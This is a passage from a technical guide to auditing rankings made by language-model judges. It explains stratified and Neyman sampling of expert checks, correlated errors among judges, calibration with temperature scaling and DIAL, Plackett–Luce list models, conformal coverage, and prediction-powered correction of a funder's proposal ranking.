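where N_h is the size of the stratum and σ_h is the standard deviation of the outcome within it. For an error rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.49 for the disputed pairs and 0.30 for the agreed ones. Multiplying by their shares of the ranking gives 0.098 and 0.240, so about 71% of the checks should go to pairs where the judges agree. Errors are rarer there, but the group is four times as large, so uncertainty about its error rate matters more to the total.

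The table compares several ways to allocate the 300 checks. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated error rate and the true one.

| Design | Disputed pairs checked | Agreed pairs checked | Errors found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 60 | about 240 | 48 | 2.1 points |
| Proportional | 60 | 240 | 48 | 2.0 points |
| Neyman | 87 | 213 | 56 | 2.0 points |
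| Equal | 150 | 150 | 75 | 2.1 points |
| Mostly disputed | 240 | 60 | 102 | 3.2 points |
| Only disputed | 300 | 0 | 120 | no valid estimate |

Neyman allocation is barely better than a random sample here. The equal split is more attractive for a funder who wants both to find errors and to get a precise estimate, because it finds over 50% more errors than a random sample and, with the right weights, gives an equally precise estimate.

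Neyman allocation helps more when one group is nearly free of errors. If the ranker were wrong on only 1% of the agreed pairs, 55% of the checks would go to the disputed pairs, and the standard error would fall from 1.6 points to 1.0. A random sample would need about 760 checks to reach the same standard error. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly finds that stratifying saves most when the model predicts human ratings well in one stratum and poorly in another.

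The gains on real data are mostly modest. In a test on questions from the MMLU-Redux benchmark, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model's uncertainty to form five strata and estimate how much the results would vary in each. The expected squared error was about 84% of that from uniform sampling, compared with 91% for proportional allocation. Uniform sampling would need about 19% more labels to match the 84% figure.

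Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much more elaborate methods improve on a simple one. They used three collections of human preferences between AI responses, plus judgments of whether 19 question-answering systems had backed up their answers with evidence. They hid the human labels and let each method select about a quarter of them to reveal. The simple method sorted the items into ten groups by judge score, sampled each group in proportion to its size and took a weighted average of the human labels. Using the judge's scores a second time, to correct the estimate, reduced the squared error by only another 1 to 5%.

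Unequal allocation sometimes helped more, but sometimes it increased the error because the judge was confident about groups of items on which human labels varied a lot. More precise estimates for each system did not always improve the chance of identifying the best one. A ranking depends on the differences between systems, and estimates of those differences also depend on whether the systems' samples share the same questions.

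### The trouble with small pilots

Neyman allocation requires knowing the error rates that the audit is supposed to find. One solution is to run a pilot first. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a pilot that checks ten items from each stratum and uses the results to divide the remaining budget among the strata.

If the true error rate among agreed pairs is 10%, a pilot of ten finds no errors 35% of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the rule would send no more checks to the agreed pairs, the largest group. To prevent this, the method adds half an error and half a correct answer to each pilot's results, so zero errors in ten gives an estimated rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%. If the pilot also found four errors in ten disputed pairs, 63% of the remaining checks would still go to the agreed pairs, close to the ideal 71%.

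*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* cites a result by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced split. In the funder's case, Neyman allocation could gain at most 0.05 of a point over proportional sampling, so a pilot isn't worth running.

Reusing the pilot's labels in the final estimate can also introduce bias. Suppose a group's true error rate is below 50%. If the pilot happens to find too few errors, the group looks uniform and gets few further checks, so the estimate stays too low. If the pilot finds too many, the group gets more checks, which bring the estimate back down. The average of all the labels therefore comes out slightly too low. The auditor can avoid this by leaving the pilot out of the estimate or by fixing its weight in advance.

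Liu and colleagues found that a cautious pilot method beat their score-based allocation for 17 of the 19 systems on the question-answering data, but its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94% of the time. On the preference data, the pilot method helped in only one of eight configurations.

### Checking where the model is unsure

An auditor can give every pair its own chance of selection instead of forming groups. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) base that chance on the model judge's uncertainty. If the judge gives the first proposal a probability p of winning, they measure the judge's uncertainty as 2 × min(p, 1 − p) and make the pair's chance of selection proportional to it. A pair with p at 55% is then nine times as likely to go to an expert as a pair with p at 95%.

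Their estimator combines the judge's predictions with weighted corrections:

(1/N) × Σ [fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ / πᵢ]

Here fᵢ is the judge's predicted answer for pair i, yᵢ is the expert's answer, and ξᵢ is 1 if an expert checked the pair and 0 if not. Unchecked pairs contribute only the prediction. Corrections from checked pairs get the same inverse-probability weights as before, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge predicts poorly. When every pair has the same chance of selection, the estimator becomes prediction-powered inference, which corrects model judgments with a few human labels.

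The added variance depends on (yᵢ − fᵢ)² × (1/πᵢ − 1), so checks should focus on items where the judge is likely to be far from the expert. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) makes the same point about surveys. Once a model's predictions are part of the estimate, the questions where those predictions leave the most error need the most human answers, even if people's answers vary more on other questions.

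Zrnic and Candès tested their method on opinion surveys, census data and protein research, and in one experiment it needed over 80% fewer labels than a classical estimate. But the method can do worse than uniform sampling. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) shows that poor uncertainty scores can produce noisy estimates and wide intervals, partly because some items' chances of selection are extreme.

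Suppose people check 300 of 14,400 pairs, and the judge is so confident about one pair that its chance of being checked is one in 1,000. If that pair is checked and the judge was wrong, it counts as 1,000 errors and raises the estimated error rate by seven percentage points. The average chance of being checked is one in 48. Giving every pair at least half that chance, one in 96, would limit the effect of any single error to 0.7 points.

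Liu and colleagues tested an adapted version of the robust method on the 19 question-answering systems. It beat uniform sampling with the same pilot for 18 of them, but beat the simple stratified average for only four. A method that beats uniform sampling may therefore improve little on proportional stratified sampling.

### Errors that judges share

Checking only the pairs on which judges disagree makes sense if judges are right when they agree. If their errors were independent, agreement among many judges would be very strong evidence that they were right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this assumption with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and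 the majority label was treated as the right answer.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula for correlated judges given earlier, the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent judges. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items. Where at least one judge dissented, the panel's majority answer was wrong 37% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a good guide to where errors are common, but it misses the errors that all the judges make.

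The unanimous items contained only about a tenth of the panel's errors, because nine judges are seldom unanimous. The funder has two judges that agree on 80% of the pairs, so half of its errors don't show up as disagreements. Adding more judges would leave fewer pairs on which they all agree, but those pairs could still contain errors.

These items may be unusually hard, because Kohli deliberately took a third of them from those that divided the human annotators most. On some, the majority label may not be the only reasonable answer. But the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 judges on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and to 1.99 on RewardBench, where the right answers are fixed.

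Choosing judges from different companies didn't make them independent. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the average correlation to 0.456. Newer models might be more independent, but the judges in Han and Kim's November 2026 study also disagreed with the same human votes far more often than independent judges would.

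Random checks work even when judges share errors, because they don't depend on the judges being right. Bad judges can make an audit based on random checks less precise, but they don't bias it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a weighted audit of this kind in simulations where the correlation between judges' errors rose from 0.16 to 0.82, and in others where all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items. The audit's error guarantees held in both cases.

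In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) used disagreement between models to choose comments for human review, but also included some on which the models agreed. Four models sorted 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods stores must stock to accept food benefits. The researchers then chose 40 for a person to read, balanced across four categories: full agreement, a two-way split over the theme, a deeper split over the theme, and disagreement over whether the comment supported the rule.

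The annotator labelled the comments without seeing the models' labels, then saw them and could revise. The revisions often introduced interpretations that no model had offered, which suggests that the models missed some of the same things. But there was only one annotator, and another might have added different interpretations. A balanced sample like this would also need weights to estimate an error rate for all 1,260 comments.

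### Three newer selection methods

Three methods from 2026 use more elaborate ways to choose which items people check, but none gives an unbiased estimate of how often a ranking is wrong.

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct a judge's pairwise verdicts. It uses a small neural network to estimate the chance that a person would agree with each verdict, and applies evidence from checked comparisons to similar ones. In each round, people check the comparisons with the highest scores for uncertainty, likely influence and difference from those already checked.

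Zhang and colleagues tested AURA on about 2,600 to 9,300 human-labelled comparisons per judge and question type, using 87 to 293 checks. Agreement with people rose by 2.4 to 3.6 percentage points for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For GPT-5.4 on coding questions, it rose from 63.9% to 67.2% with about 101 checks. Correcting the errors among 101 randomly chosen comparisons would by itself have added about 1.2 points.

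The gains of 21 to 24 points for two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, are hard to explain. On Qwen's coding verdicts, AURA reached 77.7% with 279 checks, while a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, reached only 60.3% with 7,107 labels and the same features. Other researchers should replicate a difference that large before anyone relies on it.

AURA's targeting of checks contributed little. With Gemini's coding verdicts, AURA gained 3.33 points when it chose the checks and 2.80 when they were random, a difference of about 15 comparisons out of 2,820. When Zhang and colleagues left the neural network untrained, random checks did better than targeted ones. Because AURA always selects the highest-scoring comparisons, the checked ones can't be used to estimate how often the judge is wrong overall.

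The second method, *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), estimates the correlation between a judge's scores and human scores from very few labels. It draws 20 random subsets of the items and calculates how well the judge agrees with other models on each. People then score the subset on which that agreement is closest to its value for the full dataset. The idea is that the judge's agreement with people on this subset will also be close to its value for the full dataset.

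Unell and colleagues tested Metric Match on sets of 300 items, with budgets of 5 to 50 labels, five judges and 15 kinds of human rating. Its average error was 18.7% lower than that of random subsets, which they equate to needing 32.5% fewer labels. They accepted some bias in exchange for a smaller typical error. However, Metric Match beat a random subset in only 53.8% of individual trials, and its advantage had almost disappeared at 50 labels, so it would probably do little for a funder with 300 comparisons. The method also relies on agreement among models to predict agreement with people, which can fail when the models share a bias.

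The third method, from Lail (2026), *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates *aleatoric* uncertainty, where experts disagree, from *epistemic* uncertainty, where there is too little evidence of what experts think. More labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Suppose experts seem evenly split on two items, but the first has 2 labels and the second has 40. If the judge's prediction is worth 5 labels, the evidence amounts to 7 labels for the first item and 45 for the second. The expected benefit of another label is proportional to 1/(evidence + 1)², so it is about 33 times larger for the first item. A method based only on how evenly the predictions are split would treat the two items alike.

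Lail tested this on 3,113 language questions with 100 human answers each. A GPT-5.6 model predicted how the answers to each question would split, starting with 0 to 10 of them revealed. Each selection rule then chose a tenth of the questions to receive more answers. The table shows how much total error the new answers removed, where error is the distance between the predicted and actual splits.

| Selection rule | Error removed |
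|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Choosing the questions with the highest total uncertainty was no better than choosing at random. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty did much better, but so did simply choosing the questions with the fewest labels. Lail's planned main comparison, which used a related measure of each label's value, was inconclusive. The judge's stated confidence didn't help either. It averaged 90 out of 100, although the prediction errors were three times as large as noise in the human labels would explain.

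The funder would gain little from this method at the start of an audit, because none of its pairs has labels yet. It could help later, once some pairs have several expert opinions and others have none. The method also picks the top-ranked items, so its labels have the same problem as AURA's when used to estimate an overall error rate.

### Checking near the funding cutoff

The funder might prefer to check the proposals ranked near 40th, where a small change in rank alters who gets money. Pairing each proposal ranked 31st to 40th with each ranked 41st to 50th gives 100 pairs, so the budget would cover each pair three times.

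The experts would disagree with the model on many of these pairs, but this would reveal little about the model. The two proposals in each pair are so similar that experts would often pick the lower-ranked one even if the model's order were perfect. Much of the disagreement would therefore be random, and three opinions per pair would be too few to settle the order.

Mistakes near the cutoff also matter least. With the bell curve of strengths assumed earlier, funding the 45th-best proposal instead of the 36th loses about 0.13 in strength. Funding the 41st-best instead of the 5th loses about 1, seven to eight times as much. Checks near the cutoff would miss this larger mistake if the model had ranked the 5th-best proposal 200th.

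This kind of sampling is still useful when the funder has a specific worry about borderline proposals, such as that the model gives a small bonus for polished prose. In that case, the funder should treat the proposals near the cutoff as a separate stratum, check a larger share of them, and keep some checks for the rest of the list.

### A plan for the 300 comparisons

The funder can look for errors and still get an unbiased estimate if most of its checks are random within known groups. One reasonable plan is:

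1. Before any expert reads a proposal, divide the 14,400 pairs by whether the two judges agree.
2. Reserve 150 comparisons for a random sample in proportion to the size of each group, which means 120 agreed pairs and 30 disputed ones.
3. Draw another 100 disputed pairs at random. All 250 comparisons count towards the estimate, with each agreed pair representing 96 pairs and each disputed pair about 22.
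4. Use the last 50 comparisons for pairs that staff pick by hand, such as those involving borderline proposals, damaged documents or large conflicts with earlier reviews. Leave these out of the estimate.
5. Shuffle all 300 pairs together so that the experts can't tell why they are reading each one.

With the error rates in this example, the funder would find about 64 errors in the 250 random comparisons and could estimate the overall error rate to within about 4.6 percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider in practice, because many pairs share a proposal. If the agreed pairs contain errors almost as often as the disputed ones, the second judge is a poor guide to where the errors are. In the next round, the funder should then divide the pairs by some other feature, such as topic or length.

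## Calibrating pairwise and listwise judgments

The plan for the funder's 300 comparisons treats all of the model's judgments alike, although its confidence may range from near certainty to little more than a guess. If that confidence were reliable, the funder could use it to tell which parts of the ranking to trust without having an expert read every pair.

A judge's confidence is reliable when the judge is *calibrated*. If it puts one proposal above another with 80% confidence, people should agree with 80% of such verdicts. A calibrated judge can still be of little use, for example if it reports 60% confidence in every verdict and is right 60% of the time.

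### Getting probabilities from a judge

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the prompt asks for "A" or "B", the probabilities of those two tokens, rescaled to add up to 1, can serve as the judge's confidence in each answer. If "A" gets 60%, "B" gets 15% and other tokens get the rest, the judge's confidence in A is 0.60/0.75, or 80%. Tokens that mean the same thing should be counted together, as Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did with "2" and "two" when they read ratings from token probabilities in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*. Some companies don't reveal token probabilities. These probabilities are also less informative when the model reasons before it answers, because it has usually named a winner by then and the final token's probability is close to 100%.

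Repeated runs are another way to estimate a judge's confidence. If A wins eight runs out of ten, the judge's confidence in A is 80%. But the judges in Han and Kim's study gave the same verdict every time on most pairs, so this method would put their confidence at 100% on those pairs, including many where the voters disagreed.

If the judge scores items, the difference between two scores can also indicate confidence. A four-point lead should indicate more confidence than a one-point lead, but measuring how much more requires human labels.

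A preference for whichever text comes first distorts all of these probabilities. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, deal with this by adding a position term b to the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds that item i beats item j, log(p/(1 − p)), are then

sᵢ − sⱼ + b if i comes first, and sᵢ − sⱼ − b if it comes second

where s is an item's strength in the eyes of that judge. If the stronger item leads by 1 and b is 2, it wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average of those two probabilities is 61%, which is too low, because a lead of 1 should give 73%. Averaging the log-odds, 3 and −1, gives the correct lead of 1. An auditor who asks in both orders should therefore average log-odds, not probabilities.

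### Fitting a correction

Suppose the funder's experts compare 300 random pairs, and the judge's confidence in its chosen winner falls into five groups:

| Judge's confidence | Pairs | Experts agreed | Agreement rate | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60 | 31 | 52% | 53% |
| 65% | 60 | 35 | 58% | 58% |
| 75% | 60 | 38 | 63% | 64% |
| 85% | 60 | 43 | 72% | 72% |
| 95% | 60 | 50 | 83% | 83% |

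This is a *reliability table*. The judge's average confidence is 75%, but the experts agreed with it on only 66% of the pairs. Each row has a margin of error of 9 to 13 percentage points, so a single row is weak evidence. The overall rate has a margin of about 5 points, which is smaller than the 9-point gap, so the judge is clearly overconfident.

The last column comes from *temperature scaling*, which divides the judge's log-odds by a number T. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. A program picks the T that minimises the *log loss*, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the judge gave to the expert's choice. A wrong verdict has a loss of 3.0 at 95% confidence but only 0.8 at 55%, so confident mistakes raise the average most. The best T for this table is 1.87, but with 300 pairs the true value could be between about 1.4 and 2.7.

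The corrected column looks so good partly because T was chosen to fit these same pairs. A fair test would fit T on some of the pairs and check it on the others.

The human ceiling limits the corrected confidence too. If the ceiling is 90%, a calibrated judge should rarely be more than 90% confident, even when the consensus is obvious.

*Logistic calibration* multiplies the log-odds by one number, a, and adds another, b. For pairs in arbitrary order, b should be zero, which makes the method the same as temperature scaling. Otherwise, the probability depends on which item is listed first. For example, if b is 0.5 and the judge is undecided, the formula gives A a 62% chance of beating B when A is listed first, but gives B a 62% chance of beating A when B is listed first.

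*Isotonic calibration* replaces the judge's confidence with the observed agreement rate in each group, and merges neighbouring groups wherever the rate falls as confidence rises. If experts agreed with 60% of the verdicts in one group and 56% in the next, both would get 58%. Because it uses no formula, it can correct more complicated errors, but it needs more labels. On the funder's table, it would just copy the agreement rates, including their noise.

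A single correction for all pairs can also hide a bias. Suppose that, among the verdicts the judge gives with 80% confidence, the experts agree with 90% of those favouring an unassisted proposal but only 70% of those favouring an AI-assisted one. If the two kinds of verdict are equally common, the judge looks perfectly calibrated. The funder should therefore make a separate table for each kind, which can reveal the bias. Temperature scaling can't remove the bias, because it never changes which proposal the judge prefers.

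### Whether to drop weak judges

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues that when an auditor has several judges, it is usually better to keep them all and calibrate their combined verdict than to keep only the most accurate.

If judges' errors are independent, each vote should count in proportion to log(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)). A judge who is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one who is right 30% of the time gets −0.85. The second judge is just as informative as the first, because the auditor can reverse its votes. Only a judge who is right exactly half the time adds nothing. In theory, an extra judge can never make the best possible forecast worse, but in practice the auditor has to estimate the weights from a limited number of labels.

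Li compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with smaller selections on four benchmarks, fitting on half of the labelled pairs and testing on the rest. Before calibration, dropping weak judges helped: on JudgeBench, the three most accurate judges together were right 80.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the full panel. After *beta calibration*, a more flexible relative of the logistic method, the full panel did better. It had a lower log loss than the top five judges on both JudgeBench (0.016 compared with 0.019) and RewardBench 2 (0.006 compared with 0.013).

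These losses are suspiciously low. On JudgeBench, calibration raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote from 70.4% to 100%, which rescaling one score can't normally do. Most likely, nearly all the labels had the same value, perhaps because the better answer always came first in the data. A calibrator with an added constant could then predict "first" every time and be right. If so, the calibrated results provide almost no evidence about whether weak judges help.

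The reported label requirement is doubtful too. The log loss on JudgeBench fell from 0.567 with 20 labels to 0.018 with 30. But with 20 labels, beta calibration and temperature scaling have identical losses on all four benchmarks, which suggests the software switched methods at 30. Anyone who calibrates pairs should randomly swap the items in each pair before fitting, so that a fitted constant can't reflect their original order.

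### From score differences to ratings

Calibration has a larger effect when an auditor combines many verdicts into ratings. Chatbot leaderboards often use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, tried to predict the Elo ratings that human voters would give 55 chatbots. Eight judges each scored about 25,000 Chatbot Arena battles, marking both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, in both orders. The score difference s is the average difference between the two answers' marks.

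The usual method converts s into a win or a loss, so a 9–8 result counts as much as an 8–2. Ratings built this way were off by 45.9 points on average, too high for strong chatbots and too low for weak ones. JuStRank (Gera et al.) reports similarly exaggerated gaps.

Kargi and Salinas instead counted each battle as a partial win with the probability

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

Each judge's β was fitted to human votes from battles that didn't involve the chatbot under test. The values ranged from 0.36 to 0.60. With a β of 0.5, a one-point lead in the judge's scores counts as a 62% chance of winning, and a four-point lead as 88%. The average error fell to 17.9 Elo points, which would turn a 50% win rate into 52.6%.

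The order of the chatbots hardly changed. The Spearman correlation with the human ranking moved by no more than 0.012 for any judge.

Calibration can make a ranking worse. On ComparIA, the French government's chatbot arena, larger score differences from two Qwen judges barely predicted better agreement with people. The best β for these judges was only 0.13 or 0.14, so nearly every battle counted as close to a draw. For Qwen3.5-27B, calibration reduced the average error from 82.9 to 47.8 Elo points, but it also lowered the rank correlation from 0.85 to 0.66. The error fell mainly because all the ratings moved towards the middle. The other judge, Qwen3-32B, reversed its verdict in 46.8% of comparisons when the answers swapped places.

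### Calibrating a panel with DIAL

DIAL combines many judges with a small number of human comparisons. It first estimates each judge's position preference and the strength it assigns to each item. In principle, a single pair shown in both orders is enough to separate the two, provided that chains of comparisons connect all the items. DIAL then extracts the consensus, the strengths that the judges have in common.

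The simplest version assumes that each item's strength in human judgments equals its consensus strength times a single number, c, which is estimated from the human comparisons. This number can stretch or shrink the gaps between items, or reverse the whole order, but it can't move one item past another while leaving the rest in place. Any bias the judges share therefore stays in the ranking.

An adaptive version allows the human comparisons to change the consensus itself. It minimises

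log loss on human comparisons + λ × log loss on judges' comparisons

The larger λ is, the closer the result stays to the judges' consensus, and at zero the judges have no influence. DIAL chooses the λ that best predicts each human comparison from the others, using an approximation that avoids refitting the model for each comparison.

Cai and colleagues also calculate when the judges are worth using. Estimating N strengths from n human comparisons alone adds about (N − 1)/(2n) to the log loss. Estimating only c adds about 1/(2n), plus a penalty for the difference between people's preferences and the judges' consensus. With 20 chatbots, the judges help if that penalty is below about 0.011 for 800 human comparisons, or about 0.0011 for 8,000. More comparisons reduce the estimation error but not the penalty, so a biased consensus that helps when there are few comparisons will hurt once there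 are enough of them.

In simulations with ten items and four judges, DIAL's simplest version reached a Kendall's tau of 0.98 with at most 200 human comparisons, while the human comparisons alone reached 0.75. That test favoured DIAL because the item strengths used to simulate people's preferences were exactly the judges' consensus. When Cai and colleagues made people's preferences differ from that consensus, the adaptive version's tau ranged from 0.83 to 0.94. A version that also used the judges' main pattern of disagreement reached 0.93 to 0.97.

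The tests on real data used over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three collections of human preferences. On Chatbot Arena, with 20 chatbots, fewer than 800 human votes were sometimes too few to fit a ranking. This can happen when a chatbot wins all its battles, because its estimated strength is then infinite. DIAL still produced good rankings with that few votes. With 800 votes or more, a simpler method that rescaled the same consensus raised tau by 0.017 to 0.056 over votes alone and stayed within 0.013 of DIAL. Most of the benefit at that stage therefore seems to come from using the judges rather than from the adaptive fitting.

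### Probabilities for whole lists

The *Plackett–Luce model* extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to lists. It fills the list from the top, and each remaining item's chance of taking the next place is proportional to its weight, wᵢ = e^(θᵢ), where θᵢ is the item's strength. The probability of the order 1, 2, …, n is

w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) × w₂/(w₂ + … + wₙ) × … × wₙ₋₁/(wₙ₋₁ + wₙ)

If proposals A, B and C have weights of 6, 3 and 1, A comes first with probability 6/10, and B then beats C with probability 3/4. The order A, B, C therefore has a probability of 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. It is the most likely of the six possible orders, but it is still wrong 55% of the time.

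The chance that A ranks anywhere above B is 6/9, or 67%, as in Bradley–Terry. Under the model, this figure stays the same whatever else is on the list. A language model's rankings may not follow this rule, for example if a third proposal draws attention to a flaw in A. The auditor can check by putting the same two proposals in different lists.

A language model usually returns a ranking without probabilities. The auditor can get a probability for each pair by running the model repeatedly, then correct those probabilities with human comparisons as before.

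### Effects of input order and list length

The order in which items are presented can change an LLM judge's choice even when there are only two. Li reports that judges on JudgeBench picked the same answer in both orders only 40 to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. A longer list has more positions for the model to favour or neglect, and more items for it to omit or repeat.

*Permutation self-consistency* reduces these effects. The auditor shuffles the list several times, has the model rank each version, and then finds the order that disagrees with the model's rankings on the fewest pairs. If three runs return A-B-C, B-A-C and A-C-B, the combined order is A-B-C, because A ranks above B in two runs, A above C in all three, and B above C in two.

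For example, a ranker might add 1 to the strength of whichever of two proposals comes first in the prompt. If proposal A is stronger than B by 0.5, A ranks above B 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second, so it wins 60% of random shuffles. A majority over 21 shuffles puts A on top about 82% of the time, and a majority over 101 shuffles about 98%.

Now let the ranker also add 1 to B's strength, wherever B appears in the prompt, because B has polished prose. A then wins only 40% of the shuffles, and a majority vote over 101 shuffles ranks B first about 98% of the time. Shuffling cancels a preference for a position because every item is equally likely to appear there, but it doesn't remove the preference for polished prose because B's prose is the same in every shuffle.

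Sliding windows can also leave good items too low in a long list. With windows of 20 that move up ten places at a time, only the best ten items in each window move on to the next. If the funder's 400 proposals start in random order, about 20 of the best 40 will be in the bottom half. At most ten proposals can cross into the top half in one pass, so about ten of the best 40 will stay in the bottom half even if the model never makes a mistake. Four passes would fix this if the model judged perfectly. The problem is smaller in search, where the starting order is already reasonable and the first few results matter most.

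### Testing a list against people

The simplest test of a list uses the pairs it implies. The auditor draws random pairs from the model's lists, has people compare the two items in each pair, and makes a reliability table like the funder's. If the lists have no probabilities, the table can group pairs by how far apart the two items are ranked. People should agree with the model more often about the order of the 1st and 20th items than about the order of the 10th and 11th. The margin of error should come from resampling whole lists.

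A second test is how often the human top choice falls in the model's top k. Suppose the funder draws 120 random sets of five proposals and an expert picks the best in each. That takes 600 readings, as many as 300 pairs. The model has ranked the same sets:

| Model's top k | Sets that include the expert's choice | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 (50%) | 20% |
| 2 | 86 (72%) | 40% |
| 3 | 103 (86%) | 60% |
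| 4 | 112 (93%) | 80% |

The model does much better than chance, but its first choice differs from the expert's half of the time. This test suits a funder that uses the model to draw up shortlists. It doesn't cover the order of the proposals that the experts didn't pick.

### What conformal coverage promises

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to give a guarantee about new cases. Suppose the funder wants a shortlist that includes the expert's choice at least 90% of the time. It records the model's rank for the expert's choice in each of the 120 sets and sorts these ranks from best to worst. It then takes the value in position 0.9 × (120 + 1), which rounds up to 109. The expert's choice is in the model's top three in 103 sets and in its top four in 112, so the 109th value is 4. The shortlist therefore needs the model's top four of the five proposals. The guarantee is valid but not much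 help, since the shortlist excludes only one proposal.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that swapping old and new cases would not change the probability of any result. If the new set comes from the same random draw as the other 120, its result is equally likely to take any place among the 121. The chance that it falls within the first 109 is 109/121, or just over 90%. This holds for any judge, however biased, though a bad judge makes the shortlists longer.

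This reasoning fails for a new kind of item. If next year's applicants use a writing tool that makes the model less accurate, the new errors will tend to be larger than the old ones. A new error is then no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the old errors, and coverage can drop below 90% without the old data showing it. A change of experts can have the same effect.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average across subjects, so the shortlists could include the expert's choice 99% of the time in physics but only 75% in biology.

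Kargi and Salinas used the same method to put intervals around their Elo ratings. They divided each chatbot's error by its estimated sampling noise, used 27 chatbots to find how large these scaled errors get, and tested the intervals on the other 28. With calibrated probabilities, the nominal 90% intervals covered the human rating 92 to 96% of the time and had a median width of 74 to 143 points, depending on the judge. With plain wins and losses, the median width was 132 to 261 points.

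Intervals based on the original battles covered only 71% of the ratings in a collection with newer chatbots and 82% of those on ComparIA. Recalculating the size of the errors from human ratings in each new collection restored coverage to about 94%. The formula for converting score differences into probabilities transferred well to the new collections, at least for the five judges tested, which did not include the Qwen models. An auditor may therefore be able to reuse the formula on new items but still need new human data for the intervals.

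Newer chatbots don't always break the guarantee. When Kargi and Salinas calibrated on chatbots that appeared before a cutoff date and tested on later ones, coverage averaged 93%. But all three cutoff dates were in May 2025, so this is weak evidence about longer periods.

Intervals for single texts are often too wide to rank them. In the study by Sheng and colleagues, GPT-4o mini rated the coherence of news summaries on a scale of 1 to 5, and the narrowest intervals that reached 90% coverage were 2.87 points wide on average. For factual consistency, they were only 0.69 points wide. Some methods also fell far short of their target coverage on small datasets, including one that covered the human rating only 69% of the time on a reading test with about 200 rated answers.

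### Matching marks without matching the order

A model can match the average and spread of human scores and still order the items badly. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) give an example in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. If five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, a marker who gives the same five marks in reverse has the right average and spread but a rank correlation of −1.

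Something less extreme happened with real essays at Durham University. Five models marked 55 scripts, each containing five short physics essays, and five people had marked the same scripts. In one condition, the models also saw five example scripts with their human marks. The rank correlation is between the models' average mark and the human average:

| | Average mark | Spread (standard deviation) | Rank correlation with people |
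|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | – |
| Models without guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 0.09 |
| Models with marked examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 0.03 |

With the examples, the average error of the models' combined mark fell from 13.4 to 3.2, less than half the typical difference of 6.8 between two human markers. But the models' ranking of the scripts stayed near chance. Even giving every script a 66 would probably have produced a smaller error, about 2.3, because the average of five noisy marks varies little from script to script.

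A model's marks can also become much less accurate while it still ranks most of the better answers above the worse ones. When Yeadon and colleagues gave the models deliberately wrong solutions to school and textbook questions, the models marked far too harshly, and their average error rose from 13% of the available marks to 32%. Their rank correlation with human marks fell only from 0.85 to 0.77.

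The essay result doesn't prove that the models can't recognise a good essay, because the human marks may have contained almost no stable order for the models to match. The markers barely agreed with each other, and the average rank correlation between pairs of them was 0.05. The estimated reliability of a single marker was 0.035, which gives the average of five markers a reliability of about 0.15 and limits even a perfect ranker to a correlation of about 0.39 with that average. The reliability estimate is so uncertain that the true limit could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.6.

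## Correcting a model ranking with a few human labels

Calibration adjusts a judge's confidence but doesn't change which item the judge prefers. If the judge has a consistent bias, an auditor can use the human labels to estimate what people would have chosen across all the pairs, including those nobody has read. The usual method is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which takes the judge's average over many pairs and adds the average difference (human minus judge) on the labelled pairs.

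### Correcting a win rate

Take the 300 pairs in which the funder's experts compared an AI-assisted proposal with an unassisted one. For pair i, let hᵢ be 1 if the expert favours the assisted proposal and 0 if not, and let mᵢ be the same for the model. The model can judge every such pair among the 400 proposals, so the funder knows its overall average, M. The estimate of the experts' average over all those pairs is

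M + (1/n) × Σ (hᵢ − mᵢ)

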